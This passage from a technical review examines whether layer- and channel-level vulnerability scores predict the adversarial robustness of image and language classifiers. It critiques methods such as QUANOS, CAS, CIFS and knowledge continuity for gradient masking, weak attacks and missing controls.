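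Gopal and colleagues find CLAT more robust than RiFT, with 55.37% accuracy against 53.65% for ResNet-18 under PGD. However, the perturbation budgets may differ, because CLAT was tested at 0.03, while their figures for RiFT and the adversarially trained baseline are identical to those Zhu and colleagues published for a budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314.

This small difference in perturbation budget could matter. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, found that raising the budget from 0.03 to 0.05 lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG-16 by 15.3 points. At that rate, the mismatch would account for about one point of CLAT's 1.7-point lead. Zhu and colleagues also kept the weights with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, which favours their figures. Neither difference affects the comparison between CLAT's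 highest- and lowest-scoring layers.

### Lower precision for layers that move more

Panda's method, QUANOS, repairs high-scoring layers by storing their weights and activations with fewer bits. It trains a 16-bit network for about 30 epochs and then applies the bit-width rule described earlier, which cuts a layer with a relative shift of 0.45, for example, to 9 bits. The network then finishes training at the new precision.

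Lower numerical precision can make a layer more or less robust. If values are rounded to whole numbers, a shift from 0.30 to 0.40 disappears, but a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 becomes a full 1. Whether lower precision protects a layer therefore has to be tested.

Panda measured how much accuracy dropped from clean inputs to inputs perturbed with FGSM and seven-step PGD. The VGG-19 for CIFAR-10 ended up with an average of about 5 bits per layer. Its accuracy dropped about 10 points less under FGSM, and about 15 points less under PGD, than the accuracy of a network with 5 bits in every layer. The two networks had nearly the same clean accuracy, at 90.7% and 90.5%.

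This control matches the size of the network, so it rules out low precision in general as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the score assigned the bits well. Testing that would require shuffling the same bit widths among the layers, or reversing them so that the layers with the largest shifts get the most bits.

The results for CIFAR-100 raise a more serious doubt. The table shows the drop in accuracy for adversarially trained ResNet-18s at a budget of 8/255:

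| Attack used in training | Precision | Drop under FGSM | Drop under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 bits everywhere | 43.6 | 66 |
| FGSM | QUANOS | 37.6 | 19 |
| PGD | 4 bits everywhere | 21.3 | 26.6 |
| PGD | QUANOS | 16.3 | 10.4 |

Seven steps of 2/255 are enough to reach the edge of this budget, so PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM. It does in the uniform networks, but it does much less in the QUANOS networks, which suggests gradient masking. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack needs a good substitute gradient, and repeated steps along a poor one can fail to increase the loss. Part of QUANOS's advantage may therefore come from the attack failing. Attacks that use no gradients, such as Square Attack, would help test this.

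A network with very few layers provides little test of whether vulnerability scores identify the right layer to repair. The intrusion-detection network that Nasir and colleagues aim to defend has two hidden layers, whose scores were close together. A layer picked at random would be the higher-scoring one half the time, so even a large gain in robustness from repairing the higher-scoring layer would be weak evidence that the score had found the right one.

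### Penalising and pruning vulnerable channels

Madaan and colleagues' defence has two parts. The first adds a penalty for feature vulnerability to the adversarial training loss. They define a feature's vulnerability as the average absolute difference between its clean and adversarial values. To compute the penalty, they average vulnerability over the features in each layer, then over all layers before the logits.

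The second part is a mask that switches off whole units or filters. The probability of keeping each one is learned by minimising the loss on adversarial inputs plus a term that favours small networks. This objective doesn't include the vulnerability score, although Madaan and colleagues describe the method as pruning the features with high vulnerability.

They tested each part on a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, using 40-step PGD with random restarts and a budget of 0.03:

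| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Average vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | 87.50% | 49.85% | 0.050 |
| with the penalty | 87.44% | 51.52% | 0.024 |
| with the mask | 88.36% | 55.63% | 0.022 |
| with both | 88.18% | 56.21% | 0.016 |

The penalty halved the vulnerability score but raised robust accuracy by only 1.7 points. The mask produced nearly the same score but raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points, so most of its benefit must come from something the score doesn't measure. The result was stable under longer attacks, with 56.16% accuracy after 1,000 steps of PGD.

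Pruning lowers the average vulnerability almost automatically, because a feature that is always zero can't change when the input is perturbed. The network with both parts has 76.5% of its units switched off. If the average includes those units and pruning is even across layers, the remaining units have an average vulnerability of about 0.07, which is higher than the 0.050 in the unpruned network.

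Comparisons with other networks also weaken the evidence linking lower scores to robustness. A network pruned without adversarial training scored 0.037, lower than the adversarially trained network, but its robust accuracy was only 14.30%. A Bayesian network, which learns a distribution for each weight, scored 0.267 after adversarial training and was slightly more robust than the ordinary one, with a robust accuracy of 51.87%.

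Madaan and colleagues came closest to a matched control when they pruned a network without regard to attacks and then trained it adversarially. This network was only marginally more robust than the unpruned one and had lower clean accuracy, so using adversarial inputs to choose what to prune helps. Testing the vulnerability score itself would require pruning equal numbers of high-scoring, low-scoring and random channels.

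### Suppressing channels that don't fit the class

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) observed that clean images of one class activate some channels in the layer before the logits often and others rarely, while adversarial images activate the channels more evenly. Adversarial training narrows this difference, but attacks still activate some of the rarely used channels.

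Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) adds a small classifier inside the network. The classifier averages each channel over its spatial positions and predicts the class from these averages, using one weight per channel for each class. During training, the network multiplies each channel by its weight for the correct class. At test time, it uses the weight for the class that the small classifier predicts, so a channel with a weight of 0.05 for "cat" keeps 5% of its activation when the prediction is "cat". CAS scores a channel by its importance to a class, not by how much an attack changes its activation.

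In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CAS raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.50% to 48.88%, and clean accuracy from 84.27% to 86.79%. Gains under the C&W attack were larger. CAS raised accuracy under C&W from 50.90% to 67.17% when combined with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the KL divergence between clean and adversarial outputs.

These gains were smaller under AutoAttack. Accuracy with TRADES rose only from 47.46% to 48.38% at the end of training, and from 48.28% to 48.40% at the best point during training. With ordinary adversarial training, the gains were 2.8 points at the end and 0.8 at the best point. For TRADES with CAS, accuracy was 19 points lower under AutoAttack than under C&W, so the C&W test had missed many adversarial inputs.

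As a control, Bai and colleagues kept the small classifier and its loss but didn't multiply the channels by the classifier's weights. Accuracy under PGD fell to 44.20%, below that of plain adversarial training, so the extra classifier alone doesn't explain the gain they measured.

### A stronger attack on channel suppression

An attacker can also target the small classifier. If an attack makes it predict the wrong class, the network strengthens the channels for that class. Bai and colleagues attacked the small classifier both alone and together with the final output, and still found an improvement over plain adversarial training.

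Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, let the attacker choose how much weight to give each target. Their version of CAS had small classifiers in two blocks of a ResNet-18, whereas Bai and colleagues had used one in their main tests. The plain adversarially trained network had 46.62% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The network with CAS had these:

| What the attack aims at | Accuracy with CAS |
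|---|---|
| final output only | 88.45% |
| final output and both small classifiers, as in training | 49.76% |
| both small classifiers | 47.06% |
| first small classifier only | 45.29% |
| second small classifier only | 87.87% |

When the attack targeted the final output, accuracy was higher than the 86.73% measured on clean images, so the attack had failed completely. When it targeted the first small classifier, accuracy was slightly lower with CAS than without it. Accuracy was also lower with CAS under 100-step PGD (43.22% with CAS, 44.72% without) and under two attacks from AutoAttack on 2,000 images (42.70% with, 44.00% without). On this evidence, the improvement came from attacking the wrong target, although the second small classifier may have made this version weaker than the original.

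Yan and colleagues propose a replacement, CIFS. It also puts a small classifier, called a probe, inside the network, but it scores channels by gradients. A channel's relevance is the rate at which the probe's two highest logits, added together, rise as the whole channel rises. CIFS converts each relevance g into a multiplier, for example with

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−10g))

A channel with a relevance of 0.5 keeps 99.3% of its activation, and one with −0.5 keeps 0.7%. The main experiments used a softmax over all channels instead, which concentrates the activation in the few most relevant ones.

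Using the top two logits protects against errors by the probe. Under PGD, the correct class had the highest logit for 46.6% of images in the plain network, but was among the top two for 71.7%. When CIFS used only the highest logit, fooling the probe was enough to fool the network, and robust accuracy was 47.24%, compared with 51.23% when it used two.

At the end of training, CIFS was clearly more robust than plain adversarial training, even when the attacker could choose the target. Under the two AutoAttack attacks, a ResNet-18 improved from 44.00% to 46.20% and a WideResNet-28-10 from 47.20% to 49.75%. But plain adversarial training loses robustness late in training, and most of the gain disappears if one compares the best epochs. These are the results under 100-step PGD:

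| Network | Plain, last epoch | CIFS, last epoch | Plain, best epoch | CIFS, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.72% | 48.70% | 49.47% | 49.76% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 47.08% | 51.51% | 54.17% | 52.03% |

In the larger network, stopping training at the right time worked better than CIFS. Yan and colleagues suggest that suppressing channels reduces the network's capacity, which would limit overfitting but also lower the best result. When the training method was TRADES, CIFS lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 48.83% to 43.65%.

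If reduced capacity is the explanation, suppressing other channels might limit overfitting just as well. Neither CAS nor CIFS has a control for this. Shuffling the multipliers among the channels would keep the amount of suppression the same and show whether it matters which channels the method suppresses.

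## How well the scores predict end-to-end robustness

A score can identify a good layer to retrain and still predict the whole network's robustness poorly. It can substitute for robust accuracy only if it is lower in networks that withstand attacks better. Several factors can prevent this, though not all of them affect every score.

### Later layers can ignore a shift

Suppose layer 1 of a small network turns an input (x₁, x₂) into two channels, (x₁, 100x₂), and layer 2 reads only the first channel. On the clean input (0.5, 0.5), the channels are 0.5 and 50. An attacker who raises x₂ by 0.03 moves the second channel to 53. The activation shift is 3 and the amplification ratio is 100, but the output doesn't change. Both measures make layer 1 look fragile, although no change to x₂ can cause an error.

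An attack on the output with PGD can change x₂ even though the gradient there is zero, because PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget and nothing would move x₂ back afterwards. The problem gets worse if layer 2 gives the second channel a tiny weight, such as 0.0001. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they would then move x₂ by the full budget. The second channel would again shift by 3, which would change the output by 0.0003.

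Scores that include downstream sensitivity avoid this error. Swapping the adversarial value of the second channel into the clean run gives a KL divergence of zero. The objection therefore applies mainly to activation shift, relative shift and the criticality index.

The opposite error, in which a layer shifts little but the network still fails, also occurs in real networks. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 workshop paper, examined ResNet-152 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When an attack fooled the final classifier, the activations in earlier layers still largely matched the image's original class, so stability in those layers did not mean the final label was right. Attacks aimed at one intermediate layer also had little effect on which class the other layers' activations matched.

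*A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) defines semirobustness, a measure of how robust a subnetwork is, and links it to the robustness of the full network, when each later layer depends strongly enough on that subnetwork. A layer's own score doesn't include this dependence, which would have to be measured separately.

### Layers that lose no information

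A different approach avoids the problem of discarded shifts by asking what the best possible later layers could do. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, treat the first layers of a network as a fixed function f and look for collisions. Two images u and v from different classes collide if an attacker can change both within the budget so that f gives identical activations for them. No later layer can then tell the two altered images apart, so no classifier built on f can be right about both. The smallest budget that makes them collide is

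ε_f(u, v) = min over ũ, ṽ with f(ũ) = f(ṽ) of max( ‖u − ũ‖, ‖v − ṽ‖ )

Without any layers, the attacker has to move both images to their midpoint, so the budget is half the distance between them. Layers can reduce the budget needed. In an example from the paper, f is a pair of ReLUs and the images are u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). Half the distance between them is 6.02, but moving u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5) takes a budget of only 5, and the ReLUs turn both into (4, 0).

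Bhagoji and colleagues use the collisions among all pairs of images to compute the lowest loss that any classifier on top of f could achieve under attack. If every image collided with one from the other class, the best classifier would give each class a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

They applied this to small networks that distinguish two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images, with budgets in the ℓ2 norm. In a fully connected network, the minimum loss rose at the first layer, which reduces 784 pixels to 300 activations, and again at the first ReLU. The second fully connected layer raised it only slightly more. Networks with narrower layers were less robust. In a convolutional network, the first convolution, which turns 784 pixels into more than 11,000 activations, didn't raise the minimum loss.

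This last result reveals a limitation of the framework. An injective f never gives the same output for two different inputs, so it creates no new collisions, and later layers could in principle undo it. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, point out that the framework therefore counts every injective feature extractor as perfectly robust and attributes all vulnerability to layers that reduce the number of dimensions. Intermediate layers of convolutional networks usually have far more activations than the image has pixels, so the framework can't show what each of them contributes.

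A layer may score as perfectly robust even when the network has no robust accuracy. The attack fooled Coppola and Lee's undefended ResNet-20 on every image, but the network's first convolution would still get a perfect score if that layer is injective, which is plausible because its output is large.

Wang and Cullina address this by adding a random linear projection after the layer, which multiplies the activations by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. The projection makes collisions possible, and how easily they occur depends on which differences between images the layer emphasises. Wang and Cullina find that this method gives nontrivial information about how well a layer's activations would support a robust classifier, even where the original framework gives none.

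The two-channel example shows why. Its first layer is injective, so two inputs that differ by 2 in either x₁ or x₂ need a budget of 1 to collide. After a layer projects the channels onto their sum, x₁ + 100x₂, inputs that differ by 2 in x₂ still need a budget of about 1, but inputs that differ by 2 in x₁ need only 0.01, because a tiny change in x₂ makes up for the difference. If the correct label depends on x₁, a small perturbation can then hide the difference needed to classify the inputs correctly.

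However, the projection assumes that later layers combine activations at random, which trained layers don't do. Layer 2 in the example uses only x₁, so it still takes a perturbation budget of 1 to make the actual network confuse the two inputs. The projected score describes how suitable a layer's activations are as input to a classifier, which may differ from how well the existing network uses them.

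### A low average can be a good predictor

Layers with high scores need not be the ones whose scores predict robustness. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, found a case of this in language models. Their score, k-volatility, compares pairs of ordinary examples and needs no attack:

σₖ(x, y) = E [ |L(f(x), y) − L(f(u), v)| / dₖ(x, u) ]

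Here (u, v) is a second labelled example from the data, L is the loss, and dₖ is the distance between the activations of x and u at layer k. If two film reviews have losses of 0.1 and 2.1 and their activations are 4 apart, the pair contributes 0.5. High volatility means that two inputs have similar activations at layer k but the model's loss is much lower on one than on the other.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned seven models (two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, plus GPT-2) to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They attacked the models with TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms until the predicted label changes. They averaged each model's volatility over its layers and used linear regression to predict the number of successful attacks. Volatility alone explained 35% of the variance, model type and size explained 28%, and all three together explained 48%.

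These figures are weak evidence that volatility predicts robustness. If each model supplies one data point, 35% of variance explained corresponds to a correlation of 0.59, and with seven points a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 16% of the time. Adding volatility to type and size raised the explained variance by 20 points, but in an ordinary regression with seven points, adding a column of random numbers would raise it by about 24 points on average. The comparison is only approximate because Sun and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, but the gain is no evidence that volatility adds information. Average volatility also falls strongly with model size, so it may partly reflect size.

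Sun and colleagues also ran a separate regression for each of nine depths. Volatility in the later layers best predicted the success of TextFooler, even though almost all the models had low average volatility there. They call this surprising, but the formula can explain it. The difference in loss is the same at every layer, so only the distances between activations can make one layer more volatile than another. Later layers score low if their activations lie further apart, which may have little to do with how they respond to an attack.

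A layer with small volatility scores can still predict attack success well, because prediction depends on how the scores differ between models. Suppose three models have attack success rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, late-layer volatilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and early-layer volatilities of 5.1, 5.0 and 5.2. The late-layer scores predict the success rates perfectly, although they are hundreds of times smaller than the early-layer scores. When the best of nine depths is chosen using only seven models, such a pattern can appear by luck, so the result needs to be confirmed on new models.

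Scores can also differ between networks that make identical decisions, as the rescaling of layers showed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* gives a less obvious example by comparing two kinds of final layer. An ordinary layer scores each class by the inner product z · w of the features z and a weight vector w, while the other chooses the class whose centre w is nearest to z. A given feature shift usually changes inner products by a larger percentage than distances. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average angle between the features and the correct class's weights is about 67°, so a shift of 10% of the features' length along the weights changes the inner product by about 25%. The paper concludes that the distance rule is inherently more robust.

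But the distance rule can be rewritten as an inner product:

−‖z − w‖² = 2z · w − ‖w‖² − ‖z‖²

The last term is the same for all classes, so an ordinary final layer with weights 2w and biases −‖w‖² gives every input the same label as the distance rule. The two therefore have the same adversarial inputs, even though the percentage changes differ. In the paper's test, a ResNet-34 with the distance rule kept high accuracy under small perturbations that made the ordinary version's accuracy collapse. That advantage must come from how training shaped the network or from the attack working less well on it, because the form of the rule alone cannot produce it.

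### Weak attacks and gradient masking

Most vulnerability scores compare clean activations with those that an attack produces, so a failed attack leads to a low score. Suppose the worst permitted perturbation would move a layer by 5, but the attack gets no useful gradient and produces something close to random noise, which moves the layer by 0.5. The layer then looks ten times as stable as it is. If the same attack is also used to measure robust accuracy, the score and the accuracy will agree because both overstate robustness.

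Gradient masking can have causes other than the saturated softmax and the rounding in earlier examples. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* describes another cause in the defence it proposes, which chooses class centres according to the network's first prediction. A small change to the input can switch that prediction and abruptly change the rest of the computation. The paper warns that a naive evaluation would give a false sense of security, so it also generates attacks on substitute networks with usable gradients.

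Even without masking, an improvement measured with a weak attack may not appear under a strong one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared the robustness of image classifiers using FGSM and PGD, then repeated the tests with AutoAttack. Two changes to the training set-up appeared to help under FGSM and PGD but made no difference under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

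*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019: adapt the attack to the defence, use several different kinds of attack, and check that each has converged. AutoAttack covers the last two to some extent, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack as a reason why gradient masking is unlikely to inflate the results. But AutoAttack isn't adapted to any particular defence, so unusual networks still need attacks designed for them.

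Evaluations that use only a network's output can overstate its robustness. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) studied several defences that had reported high robustness under PGD. The features inside these networks could be surprisingly easy to disturb, and the damage often carried through to the final label. An attack that used information from hidden layers found errors that attacks on the output alone had missed. A network's loss can therefore look stable around an input even when its internal features are unstable.

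This seems to conflict with the finding that attacks on intermediate layers of a ResNet-152 had little effect elsewhere. But the two studies used different networks, and *LAFEAT* concentrated on defended ones, where an attack on the output may fail because it lacks a good gradient. An attack through a hidden layer can then succeed because it is a better way to reach the same weakness.

The stronger attack corrected an overestimate of robust accuracy but did not undermine the measure itself. Its perturbations stayed within the same input budget, so the images they caused the network to misclassify were never robust. Layer scores should likewise be recomputed with several attacks to check whether the order of the layers or networks changes.

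*Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a system for automated robustness testing, reports that the system's check for gradient masking flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to have the problem. A check like this could exclude unreliable networks before anyone interprets their layer scores, but its detection rate has to be weighed against the number of false alarms.

### Why a low score is no certificate

Most layer scores are averages, so they can rank two networks in the opposite order to robust accuracy. Suppose a network's predicted label for an image changes whenever an attack moves a certain layer's activations by more than 2. In network A, the attack moves them by 1.5 on all 100 test images. In network B, it moves them by 0.5 on 80 images and by 4 on the other 20. Network B has the lower average, 1.2 compared with 1.5, but the attack changes 20 labels in B and none in A.

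| Network | Average shift | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 100% |
| B | 1.2 | 80% |

B has the lower score but is less robust. Reporting the full distribution of shifts would reveal the 20 images, but predicting robustness would also require knowing how large a shift each image can tolerate. Output divergence has the same limitation, since the predicted class can change at a very low KL divergence when the top two classes are nearly tied.

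Sun and colleagues call a model ε-knowledge continuous at layer k if its average volatility there is below ε. Because the measure is an average, unusual examples have little effect on it, even if they are highly volatile. They see this as an advantage for language, where some inputs, such as a random string of characters, have no meaningful label. But adversarial inputs are unusual by design, so a model could have low average volatility on ordinary reviews and still fail when an attacker finds a rare wording that breaks it.

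They derive a probabilistic guarantee from the average. It limits how often an input drawn at random from the data will have a large change in loss, given that its activations lie within a distance δ of a reference set A, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. One version also relies on a faulty step, which requires at least a share 1 − P(A) of all inputs to lie within δ of A, where P(A) is the share of inputs in A. If A contained 1% of inputs, at least 99% would have to lie within δ of it, however small δ was.

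Certifying a single image requires an upper limit on what any permitted perturbation can do. A score computed with an attack gives only a lower limit, because a better attack might find a larger shift. Such a score can prove that a layer is fragile, because the attack supplies an example, but it cannot prove that a layer is safe. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit, but for AlexNet it was far too high to certify anything useful.

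### When the score becomes a training target

A low score may indicate robustness in networks that were not trained to lower it. Once training rewards low scores, a network can reach them without becoming more robust, so a low score mainly shows that the optimiser succeeded in minimising it. Shrinking a layer's activations reduces its activation shift, and enlarging them reduces its volatility. Switching features off or making the attack fail also lowers the average shift.

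Madaan and colleagues' penalty halved the score it targeted but raised robust accuracy by only 1.7 points. Sun and colleagues got much larger gains when they added k-volatility to the training loss. The table shows accuracy before and after they added it. The first two attacks replace words in film reviews. ANLI is a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models. Each question is about whether one text follows from another, and the ANLI column shows the average of three rounds.

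| Model | TextFooler | Second word-replacement attack | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.9% → 75.1% | 45.2% → 84.9% | 41.3% → 45.9% |
| GPT-2 | 63.9% → 87.8% | 54.9% → 90.6% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
| T5 | 53.9% → 89.3% | 39.3% → 91.3% | 45.6% → 45.8% |

Even without the volatility scores, the attack results clearly show that the training changed how the models respond. The second attack is stronger evidence than TextFooler, because Sun and colleagues used the TextFooler results to decide which layers to penalise most. The gains on ANLI are far smaller. ANLI is a different and harder task, so the comparison is indirect, but its questions are fixed in advance, whereas TextFooler chooses which words to replace by measuring how much the model's output changes without them. Training a model to have a flatter loss may make those words harder to identify, which would be a form of masking for text.

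The training results also don't fit the simple explanation that volatility causes the vulnerability. In a test with GPT-2, even a very small weight on the penalty brought a large gain, but increasing the weight tenfold several times brought no clear further gain. Sun and colleagues suggest that the attacks that still succeeded may have changed the meaning of the reviews. The choice of layers mattered only for BERT, whose accuracy under TextFooler fell from 75.1% to 68.2% when the penalty concentrated on early layers instead of late ones. The same change lowered accuracy by less than a point for GPT-2 and T5.

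Scores can still be useful as training targets, but evidence that the trained network is robust has to come from other tests, preferably a strong attack that played no part in training and a score that the training didn't target.

### A test that a good proxy should pass

A proxy for robust accuracy should rank networks in nearly the same order as a strong attack does. Kendall's τ measures this agreement as the share of network pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and unrelated rankings average 0.

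Small samples make τ unreliable. For unrelated rankings, its standard deviation is about 0.49 with four networks, 0.25 with ten and 0.07 with 98, the number of defended networks Bunzel counted. The comparison of Fisher information with attack success used four networks. Networks that share an architecture or a training method also aren't fully independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of networks.

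Networks can be ranked by robust accuracy only if they differ in it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, so the study preferred FGSM and PGD. A smaller perturbation budget solves this problem without a weaker attack. For example, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* tests its networks with AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

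Measuring robust accuracy at several perturbation budgets is worthwhile because the best predictor at one may not be the best at another. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared vision models' robust accuracy with their scores on many benchmarks, which measured similarity to human brains and behaviour or performance on ordinary tasks. The average score for similarity to humans correlated only weakly with robust accuracy, but the correlations for individual benchmarks varied widely, and some changed considerably as the budget grew. Many of the benchmarks that still predicted robustness at high budgets measured, to some degree, a model's bias towards texture. Among so many benchmarks, a few will correlate well by chance, so the best predictors need testing on networks that weren't used to select them.

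The attacks used to measure robust accuracy should differ from the one that produced the score, because a masked gradient can otherwise affect both, as described above. Using a different norm would make the test harder still. *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across attack norms for its ten networks, so even a perfect proxy for ℓ∞ robustness could mispredict robustness under another norm.

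The layer score also has to improve on predictions made from simpler measures. Clean accuracy alone correctly ranks the robust accuracy of the three adversarially trained networks in the RobustBench table near the beginning. The undefended network breaks the pattern, but output divergence under attack would probably identify it without any measurement of hidden layers. A fair test would be to predict robust accuracy from clean accuracy and output divergence, then add the layer score and see whether the predictions improve for networks left out of the fit. Leaving out whole families of architectures would be stricter than leaving out single networks.

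*Auto-ART* comes close to parts of this test with RDI, a whole-network score that makes screening about thirty times faster. On ten leading RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, RDI and AutoAttack had a τ of 0.82 (reported 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.93), which means they ranked about four of the 45 pairs differently. The result was stable across five random seeds, but every run used the same ten networks. These are among the most robust networks available, so the figure may not apply to ordinary ones.

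A second study covers a wider range. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined 18 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to that of the RobustBench leader. For each class, they started from random noise and changed it until the network assigned it to the class with over 90% confidence. They then measured in how many directions the resulting images varied, using the participation ratio:

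d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

The λⱼ are the variances of the images along their main directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 10. For the undefended network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so images it classified as cats with high confidence could vary in almost any direction. d averaged about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for real images of one class.

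Across the 18 networks, d fell as robust accuracy rose. None of them was trained to reduce d, so training on the score can't explain the relationship. The score is less useful for telling weak networks apart. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had values from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the frog value was almost the same as in the undefended network.

The fixed threshold of 90% may explain part of the trend. Standard networks often give correctly classified test images a confidence of 95% or more, whereas robust ones give 60% to 70%, so a confidence of 90% is typical for a standard network but extreme for a robust one. As with the Fisher information, rescaling a network's logits could change d without changing any predicted label. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the trend remains. Salvatore and colleagues also do not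 test whether d adds predictive power beyond clean accuracy and output divergence.

Both scores describe whole networks. Testing a layer or channel score the same way would first require a rule for combining each network's scores into one number, such as their average or maximum, so that networks of different depths can be compared. The rule has to be chosen before looking at robust accuracy, because trying many depths and combinations on a few networks will almost always turn up one that fits.
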